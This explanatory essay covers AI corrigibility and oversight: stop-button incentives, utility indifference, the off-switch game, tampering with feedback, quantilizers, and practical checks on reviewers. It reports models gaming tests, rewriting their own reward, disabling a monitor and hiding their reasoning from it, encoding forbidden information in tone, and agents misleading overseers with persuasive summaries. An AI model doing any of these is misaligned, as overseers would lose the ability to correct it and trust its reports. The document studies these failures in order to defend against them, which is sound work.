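A filter that keeps only the jobs nobody stopped favours disconnecting the button far less than a planner does. Jobs with the button disconnected always survive and the others survive 70% of the time, so the filter multiplies the odds of disconnection by about 1.4. A planner that works out the average for each option and picks the higher one disconnects the button every time.

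### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a person keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign that it is turning against people. This gives the system a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the system indifferent to whether the detonator goes off.

Soares and colleagues write a version of this for the stop button. Let N be the agent's ordinary score and S its score for shutting down properly. The agent receives

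N, if nobody presses the button

S + f, if somebody presses it

with f = E[N | no press] − E[S | press]

E means the average the agent expects, and f is a compensation term that depends on the agent's earlier action. With this compensation, the warehouse robot expects 10 points from a job if it leaves the button connected, whether or not anybody presses it, and 9 if it disconnects the button. It therefore leaves the button connected. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this score never gives up any points to change the chance of a press. After a press, the agent can no longer affect f, so its best option is to shut down properly.

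The agent also has no incentive to keep the button useful. Suppose it writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and an extra hour's work would make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. Even if S includes a huge penalty for machines that keep running, f rises by the same amount and cancels it. The agent gains nothing from the extra hour's work, so it doesn't do it. The button therefore controls less as the agent hands more work to other machines and programs.

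The payment also gives the agent a reason to press the button. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The payment is based on the cases without a press, so the agent now expects 10 however the coin lands. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". The agent rates each action by the histories in which nobody objects, much as the Outcome Pump keeps only those histories.

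The reverse case is worse for people. If the agent's ordinary score is flawed, its supervisors may well press the button when that score is about to become very high. The histories without a press are then the low-scoring ones, and the agent can raise its expected score by altering the supervisors so they no longer object.

A later version, *causal indifference*, fixes much of this. Carey and Everitt (2023) explain in *Human Control* that it scores each plan in two imagined cases, one where somebody gives the shutdown instruction and one where nobody does, and ignores any effect the plan has on which case occurs. The agent then gains nothing from an arm that presses the button, and machinery that ignores the instruction lowers the plan's score. But neither kind of indifference gives the agent a reason to keep its overseer well informed. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users because flattery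 earns higher ratings, and this also makes them less likely to object. Indifference removes any gain from the missing objections, but the higher ratings still give the chatbot a reason to flatter.

Hudson's repair first lets the agent refuse a shutdown request without losing any score, so it no longer has a reason to give up score to prevent the request. If the agent accepts, it receives the score it would expect from refusing, plus a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, the warehouse robot gets 10.1 for leaving the button connected and accepting a stop, which is what the developers want. It gets 10 for leaving the button connected and refusing, and at most 9.1 for disconnecting it.

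The repair works only if disconnection carries at least a small penalty and the agent considers only its immediate score. The second condition also explains why Hudson's result is compatible with *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which proves that no single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in general. That proof covers agents that add up rewards over time. Hudson's agent doesn't add them up, because the score for each action already includes a prediction of its later consequences. The agent may still prevent a shutdown by accident, and Hudson relies on the original goal to make it keep people informed.

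### A benevolent agent with a stop button

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even an agent with good goals might interfere with the button. An agent that wants human welfare has no reason to get rid of people, but it may have a reason to manage the few who can stop it. If ten people hold the button and a million benefit from the agent's work, any harm to the ten barely affects total welfare. The argument depends on the agent being so sure of its goal and its competence that it sees no value in correction. An agent that expects correction to improve its work has a reason to keep the button, and that reason doesn't weaken as the number of people who benefit grows.

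*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already analysed an agent of this second kind. Suppose a household robot is designed to do what its owner wants and could clear out a storeroom. The owner knows what clearing the room is worth, but the robot estimates an 80% chance that it is worth 10 to the owner and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because the owner needs the things inside.

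| Robot's choice | Average value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Clear the room without asking | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask, and let the owner switch it off | 8 |

Asking is best because the owner stops the robot only when clearing the room would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational owner, the robot never gains by disabling its switch. If it is unsure whether the action is good or bad, it strictly prefers to leave the switch alone.

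This works because the robot treats the press as information about what the owner wants. A fault that switched the robot off at random would provide no such information, so the robot would gain by preventing it. The warehouse robot likewise gains by preventing presses, because its score is calculated as if they were random faults.

### How much error the game can tolerate

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly a fraction e of the time, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting without asking as long as e is less than a third. But if the robot is 99% sure that clearing the room is good, asking is better only if e is less than about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. The car can work out what it should do and the toddler can't, so nobody would want it to offer the toddler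 an off switch.

The robot's incentive to ask also depends on the kind of error the owner makes. Wrongly stopping good actions gives the robot a reason to avoid asking, while approving everything only weakens its reason to ask. Suppose the owner never stops a good action but catches only 13.6% of bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught planted commands. Asking then adds about 0.5 to the robot's average instead of 4. If each question subtracted 1 point for the owner's time and annoyance, the robot would do better not to ask.

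Developers can't simply make the robot very unsure of itself, because a robot that learns too little from the evidence about what people want will often make poor proposals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from, so deference hurts performance more in complicated jobs.

They also assume that asking the owner has no downside and that the robot can learn what the owner wants only from whether the owner presses the switch. If it can find out some other way, the robot may do better to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. The most important assumption is that the robot is already trying to do what the owner wants. Soares and colleagues had described a system that is uncertain about the wrong thing. It tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know which drugs produce the most. It would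 try to learn about the drugs, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the goal.

### When the agent knows something the owner doesn't

The game also assumes that the owner knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system the computer has. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely.

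| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| User has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with the new system should accept, because it is worth 2 on average. The average result is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives the highest possible average, 1.75. So an assistant with the same aims as a perfectly rational user still bypasses the user half the time.

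This seems quite benign, since the user could agree to the arrangement in advance. If the assistant could also say which kind of code it has, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can always have the final say without worsening the average result. But they also find that allowing limited communication or giving the human more information sometimes makes the best assistant defer less, so an overseer can't assume that better reporting always makes the veto safer.

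### Keeping the overseer able to object

An agent that always obeys a stop request can still avoid shutdown if nobody makes one. Carey and Everitt therefore require vigilance and caution as well as obedience. *Vigilance* means that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they have seen, letting the agent continue is worse on average than shutting it down. *Obedience* means that a request shuts down the agent and everything it has set running. *Caution* means that a shutdown does no harm on average, which stops the agent from protecting itself by becoming indispensable.

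An agent that meets all three conditions does no harm on average. It stops when the human asks it to, and stopping does no harm on average. When the human lets it continue, continuing is at least as good as stopping.

Vigilance is demanding because it is defined by how the agent actually behaves, not how the human thinks it behaves. If most of an agent's reassuring reports hide serious faults, a vigilant human must object to a reassuring report even when no fault is visible in it. The deputy head who approves a timetable because the summary sounds sensible may not be vigilant, even if they overlooked nothing in the summary.

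Carey and Everitt show that indifference and the off-switch approach guarantee these conditions only under strong assumptions. Indifference assumes, for example, that an agent with no stake in the instruction will leave its overseer vigilant, but the flattering chatbot violates this assumption. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm makes the three conditions explicit constraints on how the agent pursues its task.

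Checking whether someone is vigilant requires knowing which outcomes are good for them. A developer who knew that exactly could build an agent to pursue those outcomes and would have much less need for a veto. In practice, developers would have to rely on partial measures, such as training the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. The conditions also leave room for some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good enough that a vigilant person wouldn't stop it.

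### Feedback that the learner can change

The theories above describe agents that reason about a button. A learning system can come to tamper without such reasoning if tampering changes the feedback it learns from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, model this with

recorded approval = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The first term, δ(s, k), is how much the overseer really approves of action k in situation s. The second, c(s′), is an error in the record that depends on s′, the situation after the agent has acted. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer judges the action the agent has just taken, so the agent can raise its recorded approval by doing something the overseer likes or by increasing the error.

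Suppose the overseer gives 5 points for doing a job and none for interfering with the recorder, but interfering adds 100 points to the next score it records. Ordinary training uses the recorded scores, which are 5 for the job and 100 for interfering, so it teaches the agent to interfere.

One remedy is to have the overseer score a description of each action before the agent carries it out. An action can't alter a score that the overseer has already recorded. This is slow because the agent has to wait for a person at every step.

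Uesato and colleagues avoid the wait with *decoupled approval*. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one and receives feedback on the other. If it interferes with the recorder, the extra 100 points go to whichever action the overseer was judging, so interfering gets no special credit. The second column below assumes that the agent interferes 10% of the time.

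| Average recorded approval | Ordinary training | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job | 5 | 15 |
| Interfere with the recorder | 100 | 10 |

The job now leads by 5 points, the same as its lead in real approval, however often the agent interferes. Interference makes the feedback noisier but doesn't change which action it favours.

This assumes that interference shifts all feedback equally. Suppose interfering adds 100 points only when the overseer is judging interference. The job then averages 5 points and interference averages 100q, where q is how often the agent interferes. Training favours the job while q is below 5%, but favours interference if q is ever above that. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that decoupling still helps when interference is rare. They also think the assumption of equal shifts is too strong for many real settings.

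A veto is a yes or a no, so interference can't shift it by a fixed number of points. If interference makes the recorder show "pass" for everything, ordinary training rewards interference and good work equally, since both always pass. With decoupled approval, if an agent interferes 10% of the time, good work passes every time and interference passes 10% of the time. This gap shrinks as interference becomes more common, but it doesn't reverse. If interference erases only the vetoes on interference, the protection is much weaker, as it was with points.

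### Tampering in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested these ideas in a 3D simulation where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor records the agent's feedback score, and the agent can change this record by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the record ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10 points.

The agents that learned from approval received an approval score for each action as a whole, including its later consequences. They considered only the next score. Q-learning and policy gradients are standard training methods.

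| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent with a secure score | 6% | 14.8 |

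The comparison agent learned from a score that the blocks couldn't affect, so it had no reason to push them. It still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by bumping into them, and the decoupled policy-gradient agent disturbed them no more often. Standard training produced an agent that tampered most of the time and collected almost nothing.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Learning from approval and looking only one step ahead reduced tampering from 78% to 18–26%. These agents moved the blocks when they came across them on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Whether that is enough depends on how often an agent encounters opportunities to tamper in the normal course of a task. A coding agent, for example, has to open the tests to run them.

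Penalizing tampering directly can teach an agent to evade the detector. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had trained without it. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against it, penalizing suspected tampering and ending the episode early, the agent tampered without triggering the early ending in 46% of episodes.

The overseer in these experiments was a neural network that had learned the task with a secure score. It gave accurate approval for any action, including ones the agent never took, and did not try to detect tampering. People would find it harder to give accurate approval, because they would often have to imagine what an action would have led to. The averages come from only two training runs per method, and the standard agent's tampering rate differed by 20 percentage points between runs.

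### What a verdict in advance doesn't protect

Asking for a verdict before the agent acts prevents the action from altering the recorded verdict, but the agent can still distort the overseer's judgement through how it describes the plan. Suppose an agent asks for permission to "free up disk space" without mentioning that it plans to delete the only backup. The overseer approves, the system records the approval correctly, and the agent deletes the backup. The same thing happens if the agent mentions the backup but argues convincingly that nobody needs it.

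Decoupling has the same limit, since Uesato and colleagues assume that the overseer's approval is accurate. An agent can also change the overseer gradually, as in their example of a personal assistant that learns to make its user easier to please. Decoupling removes the incentive to do this if the user becomes equally more generous about everything. But it may not help if the user comes to prefer the kind of advice this assistant gives, because that shift favours the assistant's own behaviour.

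The size of an action also matters. A single verdict on "reorganize the company's servers" may cover thousands of steps, far more than a verdict on "move the left arm", and some of those steps could remove the overseer's access. The last reliable chance to veto is then before the action starts, so the overseer needs to know about those steps before approving it.

### What language models have done

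The clearest evidence of tampering by language models comes from tasks with automatic graders. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) found that a model trained on easier kinds of cheating went on to rewrite its own reward, though in well under 1% of trials.

Cases have since turned up in ordinary evaluations. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task's setup to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models could say that users wouldn't want this, so they hadn't simply misunderstood what users wanted. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding agents from three companies and found that all sometimes cheated, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists two cases in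 which the model altered a scoring system to always give perfect scores.

Overall cheating rates are a poor guide to how common tampering is, because most of them combine several kinds of behaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), they range from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change a task's constraints, which is close to tampering. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose rates were under 1%, much of the cheating involved leaked information instead. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model tested looked for hidden answers, mostly on the hardest problems. A model that finds the answer has cheated, but the test would still reject a wrong answer.

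Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. If so, selection favoured a way around an automatic check. *EvilGenie* finds that cheating became less common among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable, so selection doesn't have to keep favouring such shortcuts.

A low rate per task can still matter in long runs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played a series of games while keeping a memory of earlier ones. Two never cheated. The other three often needed several games to discover a way to cheat, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. In a long project, one successful attempt to alter the tests could therefore affect every later check.

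Hudson's experiment with language models comes closer to a veto. Three models had to write code for tests they could pass only by cheating. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it saw that they planned to cheat. When the instructions mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. When the instructions gave them Hudson's modified goal instead, they disabled it in 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning from the monitor also fell, from 17% of runs to 0.1%. The models still cheated on the tests about 90% of the time.

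None of these cases shows an AI system disabling a human's veto because selection had favoured doing so. The coding agents altered automated tests. Hudson's models disabled another model, but their instructions had given them the goal and mentioned the option, and the experiment did not select or train them to do it. In the apple simulation, training did favour tampering, but the overseer was a neural network. Summer Yue's attempts to stop her email agent failed because the agent had lost an instruction.

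This is only weak reassurance, because none of these studies both selected agents for avoiding human vetoes and gave them a way to disable one. In everyday use, successful tampering would be easy to miss, since the log would show a finished task and no objection.

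## Designs that keep a missing veto informative

Developers can make a log with no objections more informative by selecting less strongly, asking reviewers to respond explicitly, testing whether reviewers catch faults, and changing what agents learn from. Each method addresses only some of the reasons a reviewer might stay silent, and most slow the work or lower its quality.

### Picking at random from the top

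Selecting less strongly helps against every kind of objection-suppressing outcome, including kinds nobody has thought of. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise way to do this, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example, picks from the top 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a system that always takes the highest-scoring action.

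Let D(a) be the chance of action a in the trusted distribution, Q(a) its chance under the quantilizer, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never below zero. The quantilizer drops the lower-scoring actions and scales up the rest to fill the gap, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm is therefore

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) h(a)

or at most 1/q times the harm expected from the trusted distribution. This is true however bad the score is, even if it puts the most harmful actions at the top. A veto filter has the same ceiling, 1/P(pass), but there the reviewers' rejections determine the acceptance rate. With a quantilizer, the developer fixes it in advance.

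Suppose one in 10,000 timetables written by experienced teachers has a fault that no reviewer would notice. A school collects 1,000 timetables from such teachers and ranks them by score. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and, as the worst case, that faulty timetables always score highest.

| Draft chosen | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of the hidden fault |
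|---|---|---|
| Any of the 1,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Random pick from the top 100 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| Random pick from the top 10 | 2.6 | 1% |
| The top draft | 3.2 | 9.5% |

Picking from the top 100 drafts instead of taking the top one gives up nearly half of the gain in score but makes the fault almost a hundred times less likely. With a million drafts, the top draft would almost certainly have the fault, while a random pick from the top 10% would have a 0.1% chance of it.

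The guarantee depends on how rare the fault is in the trusted distribution. If a language model writes the drafts and 5% of them have the fault, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could pick a faulty draft up to half the time, and one with q = 0.05 could do so every time. The inequality still holds in the second case, but its limit is 20 times 5%, or 100%, so it gives no protection.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. It also warns that stricter selection will seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

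*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that when the trusted distribution comes from a model trained to imitate people, staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to those people. Because the imitator is trained on limited data, it may give some probability to actions the people would never take, and selection can then make those actions more likely. The paper finds that more training data reduces this problem only extremely slowly, and it recommends an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain.

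The bound also requires that harm is never negative. Suppose half the actions in the trusted distribution have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The average harm is zero, but if the harmful half scores higher, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only from that half. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

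Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes six decisions in a row, a particular sequence of actions can become a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but the developer then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot was meant to move forward without falling but scored points for leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers trained on people's best-scoring attempts got better results than the maximizing agents in all three games. However, agents that copied all the attempts did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the games, and quantilizers clearly beat them only in the leaning game, with q = 0.01. This is decent evidence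 that a quantilizer is safer than a maximizer when the score is bad, but weak evidence that it improves on the people it learns from.

Soft best-of-n, which Khattar and colleagues tried on the robot arm, and Yu and colleagues' pessimistic scoring also rely less on the highest scores.

### Counting the discards

A school that already uses a veto filter can get some of the same protection by recording how many drafts it discards, because the acceptance rate limits how much more common suppressing drafts can become among the accepted ones. Without that count, a school that kept one draft out of four looks the same as a school that kept one out of 5,000, since both have one timetable and no complaints.

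The count must include every stage. If a model discards 99 of every 100 drafts before the staff see them, and the staff pass half of the rest, the acceptance rate is one in 200. Drafts that somebody abandoned after rewriting the instructions count too. The record should come from the software that runs the process, since a model that reports its own discards may leave some out.

This takes almost no effort and works whatever the reason for the missing veto. But it shows only how strong the selection was, not whether the surviving draft is bad. It also misses selection during training, which can make a fault common before the first draft is written.

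### Asking for an informed yes

Many systems proceed unless somebody objects, so an overseer who is asleep or incapacitated is counted as agreeing. Requiring explicit approval prevents this mistake.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 plans are bad, and a reviewer opens 60% of the plans. The reviewer rejects 80% of the bad plans they open and 5% of the good ones.

| Per 1,000 plans | Silence counts as consent | The reviewer must say yes |
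|---|---|---|
| Good plans that go ahead | 873 | 513 |
| Bad plans that go ahead | 52 | 12 |
| Share of these that are bad | 5.6% | 2.3% |
| Plans left waiting | 0 | 400 |

Requiring an explicit yes stops more than three-quarters of the bad plans that would otherwise go ahead. But it also holds up 360 good ones, and a company with 400 plans in a queue will be tempted to drop the requirement.

Explicit approval also does little if it takes only a click. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands that way. Approval works better when it requires information that an inattentive person couldn't supply. Before an agent deletes files, for example, the software could ask the user where another copy is and check that it exists. A user who thinks the agent is clearing out temporary files would discover the mistake when they had no location to enter. The school could ask the deputy head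 to enter the floor of every room on the timetable of the pupil who uses a wheelchair, which would reveal the fault that wasn't apparent from the room numbers.

Having reviewers confirm facts therefore helps when they overlook a fault as well as when they are absent, but only for the facts that somebody thought to ask about. If the agent fills in the answers, or the form is the same every time, reviewers will soon go back to approving without checking. They also need a source other than the agent's summary, or they may copy its mistakes. This takes time, so it makes most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar practice called "action gating", which requires explicit verification before an agent does anything consequential.

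When people can't be made to answer, counting how many stay silent may still be informative. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) studied this on eBay in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*. Many buyers didn't rate the seller after a purchase, and those who did so rarely left a negative rating that the average seller's ratings were over 99% positive. This made it hard to tell good sellers from bad.

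Nosko and Tadelis calculated each seller's "effective percent positive" by dividing positive ratings by all sales, including those that drew no rating. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one has made 120 sales and the other 200. Both have 99% positive ratings, but their effective figures are 82.5% and 49.5%. The average across eBay was about 64%, so sellers could differ far more on this measure than on the ordinary percentage of positive ratings.

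They then ran a field experiment in which eBay showed a random group of buyers search results that favoured sellers with a higher effective percent positive. Those buyers were more likely to buy again. So a sale with no rating was a bad sign on average, even though the buyer hadn't complained. This makes sense if satisfied buyers often leave a rating and many dissatisfied ones go elsewhere without leaving one.

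A company with an AI agent could likewise record approvals, vetoes and missing replies separately, then check which best predicts that a user will later undo the work. Silence may not be a bad sign in this case, though, because a missing reply reveals little if users rarely reply. The measure would also become less useful if the company trained the agent on it, since the agent could learn to pester people for approval.

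### Planting known faults

None of this shows whether a reviewer would have objected to a bad plan. A tester can check directly by slipping plans with known faults into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer vetoes.

Let c be the share of planted faults that the reviewer catches and r the share of real actions that are bad. If real faults are as easy to catch as planted ones, the chance of seeing no vetoes in n real actions is (1 − rc)^n. This falls below 5% when r is more than about

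3 / (nc)

so a record without vetoes is good evidence that r is lower than that. For 300 actions and a reviewer who catches 85% of planted faults, the limit is 1.2%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, it is 7.4%. If the reviewer catches none, the 300 silences are worthless.

Airports have long done this with luggage screeners. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that real weapons and bombs rarely turn up, so many airports project stored X-ray images of them onto the images of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners who don't respond in time get a message that they missed a projected image. Screeners also get a message when they catch one. These messages give them the feedback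 that most overseers of AI systems lack.

Planted faults can be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening*, found visible flaws in one in six planted images. The flaws had little effect on detection compared with other factors, so planted images don't have to be perfect. But a tester who plants faults in code should vary the style of the faults, or reviewers may learn to recognise them.

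Planting faults also changes how reviewers behave. If one real action in 1,000 is bad and the tester plants a fault in one of every 50, reviewers see faults about 20 times as often as before. People overlook fewer faults when faults are common, so frequent planting should make reviewers more careful. This is useful, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

Estimating a reviewer's catch rate takes more planted faults than one might expect. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The tester also has to count vetoes of actions known to be good, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted fault. Somebody also has to make sure a planted command can't run if the reviewer approves it.

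More seriously, testers can plant only the faults they can think of. A screener's results on planted knives and guns don't show how well they would detect a new kind of bomb. Planted faults also usually lack the persuasive summary that an agent might attach to a real one. A tester can have a model write such summaries, though they may be less convincing than those of an agent trained to win approval.

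Somebody also has to press stop from time to time and check that everything stops, because a planted fault doesn't test whether a veto works. The test should use realistic conditions. Summer Yue's email agent, for example, had worked well on a small inbox before it ignored her on the real one.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed faults to decide when a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They would also test the agent similarly, for example by asking it to summarize a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't.

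### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An agent that learns from final results may learn to take early steps that keep its later actions from drawing objections. It might write easy tests that its bad code will later pass, and neither step may look worth a veto. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing the reward for such preparation.

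In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training score for a step includes the rewards of every later step. Under MONA, it includes only the reward for that step and the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing what the step leads to. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those in which the overseer could see why each step would be useful.

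Suppose an agent writes tests and then code. Easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point for being correct, but the code earns 1 point on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours easy tests, which total 2 points instead of 1.6. MONA leaves the code's later score out of the reward for writing tests, so both kinds earn 1 point and the agent gains nothing from easy ones. If the overseer gives any extra credit for thoroughness, the agent will learn to write thorough tests.

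Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and was scored on whether it passed its own tests. Because Gemini could already solve most of these problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

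The model was trained ten times with each method, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then to write programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its recorded scores were high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, its recorded scores were lower, but it did better on the separate tests.

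In this case, the lower recorded score involved no loss of real quality. In general, though, an agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have given it a low mark, so a MONA agent would have had little reason to learn it. Partly because of this limitation, they don't recommend MONA for current systems and would prefer better monitoring for now.

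MONA also depends on how the overseer forms the estimate. In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances neutrally for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The monitor didn't detect this. The model trained with MONA didn't signal nationality in this way.

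But the hidden signals came back when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation. A fixed copy of the model finished the task, and its result became the approval score. This suggests that checking results is not always safer than judging plans. Results are useful for deciding whether to keep a piece of work, but training on them can teach the agent to manipulate them.

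*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studies what happens when the overseer is imperfect. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid game, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera. Using Farquhar and colleagues' released results, Heath confirmed that the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent, with approval calculated exactly, never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

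Heath then replaced the exact approval with a model trained on examples. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agents may simply have needed more training. It is still unclear how much an imperfect overseer would reduce performance.

MONA removes the training reward for disabling a future veto, but the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. A flattering reply or a false summary earns approval immediately, so a short horizon doesn't prevent this. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its actions makes this more likely. The steps also have to be small enough for the overseer to judge, or the agent could carry out a whole scheme in one step. Decoupled approval, which has a related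 aim, also relies on the overseer judging accurately.

### Keeping reviewers alert

The remaining weakness is the reviewer, who may be tired or persuaded by the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate friction, small obstacles that make people think before they approve. The reviewer might have to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Recording a view first makes the reviewer harder to persuade and leaves a record of how often the agent changed their mind.

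*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this kind of friction on people receiving AI advice and found that it reduced their reliance on the AI's recommendations significantly more than simple explanations did. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it. People who enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than others, so friction may be less effective for the reviewers who most need it.

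For approval fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, shifts and rotation, in which people move between tasks or between working with and without the agent. They cite a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people monitored an automated engine gauge in a flight simulation and missed many of its failures. After doing the job by hand for ten minutes, they caught more of the later failures. Mitchell and colleagues also cite Helton and Russell's *Rest is best* (2015), which found that people who had been watching for rare signals recovered better with a rest than with a different task, so rotation may be a poor substitute for a break.

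These experiments didn't involve AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues don't report a trial of their own. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* includes a four-month field study of how long airport screeners work at a stretch. A company that plants faults could run a similar trial by giving half its reviewers more breaks and comparing how many faults each half catches.

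Rotation helps even when reviewers aren't tired, because an agent has less opportunity to learn what one person will let through if the reviewer changes from week to week. But a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has already done, and a plan that looks harmless on its own may be dangerous after last week's changes. Handover notes reduce this risk if someone other than the agent writes them.

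Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers who don't benefit from what they approve. A deputy head who would get Friday afternoons off under one of the drafts shouldn't decide whether it passes. This is easy to arrange in a large organisation, but impossible for somebody using an agent alone.

### Two projects with no vetoes

Suppose two companies each use an agent to move their customer records to a new system. Each agent submits 300 actions for review, and the only vetoes in either log are on planted faults. Both companies abandoned any attempt that drew any other veto and kept the first one that didn't.

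| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions vetoed | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Actions that went ahead because nobody replied | 0 | 260 |
| Planted faults vetoed | 34 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Attempts, including this one | 3 | 400 |
| Stop command | Tested during the project | Never tested |
| Actions an expert rechecked | 60, none bad | 0 |

The planted faults make the biggest difference. With a catch rate of 85%, the formula above gives an upper limit of about 1.2% on the share of bad actions in Project A, or four actions. With a catch rate of 10%, the limit for Project B is 10%, or 30 actions.

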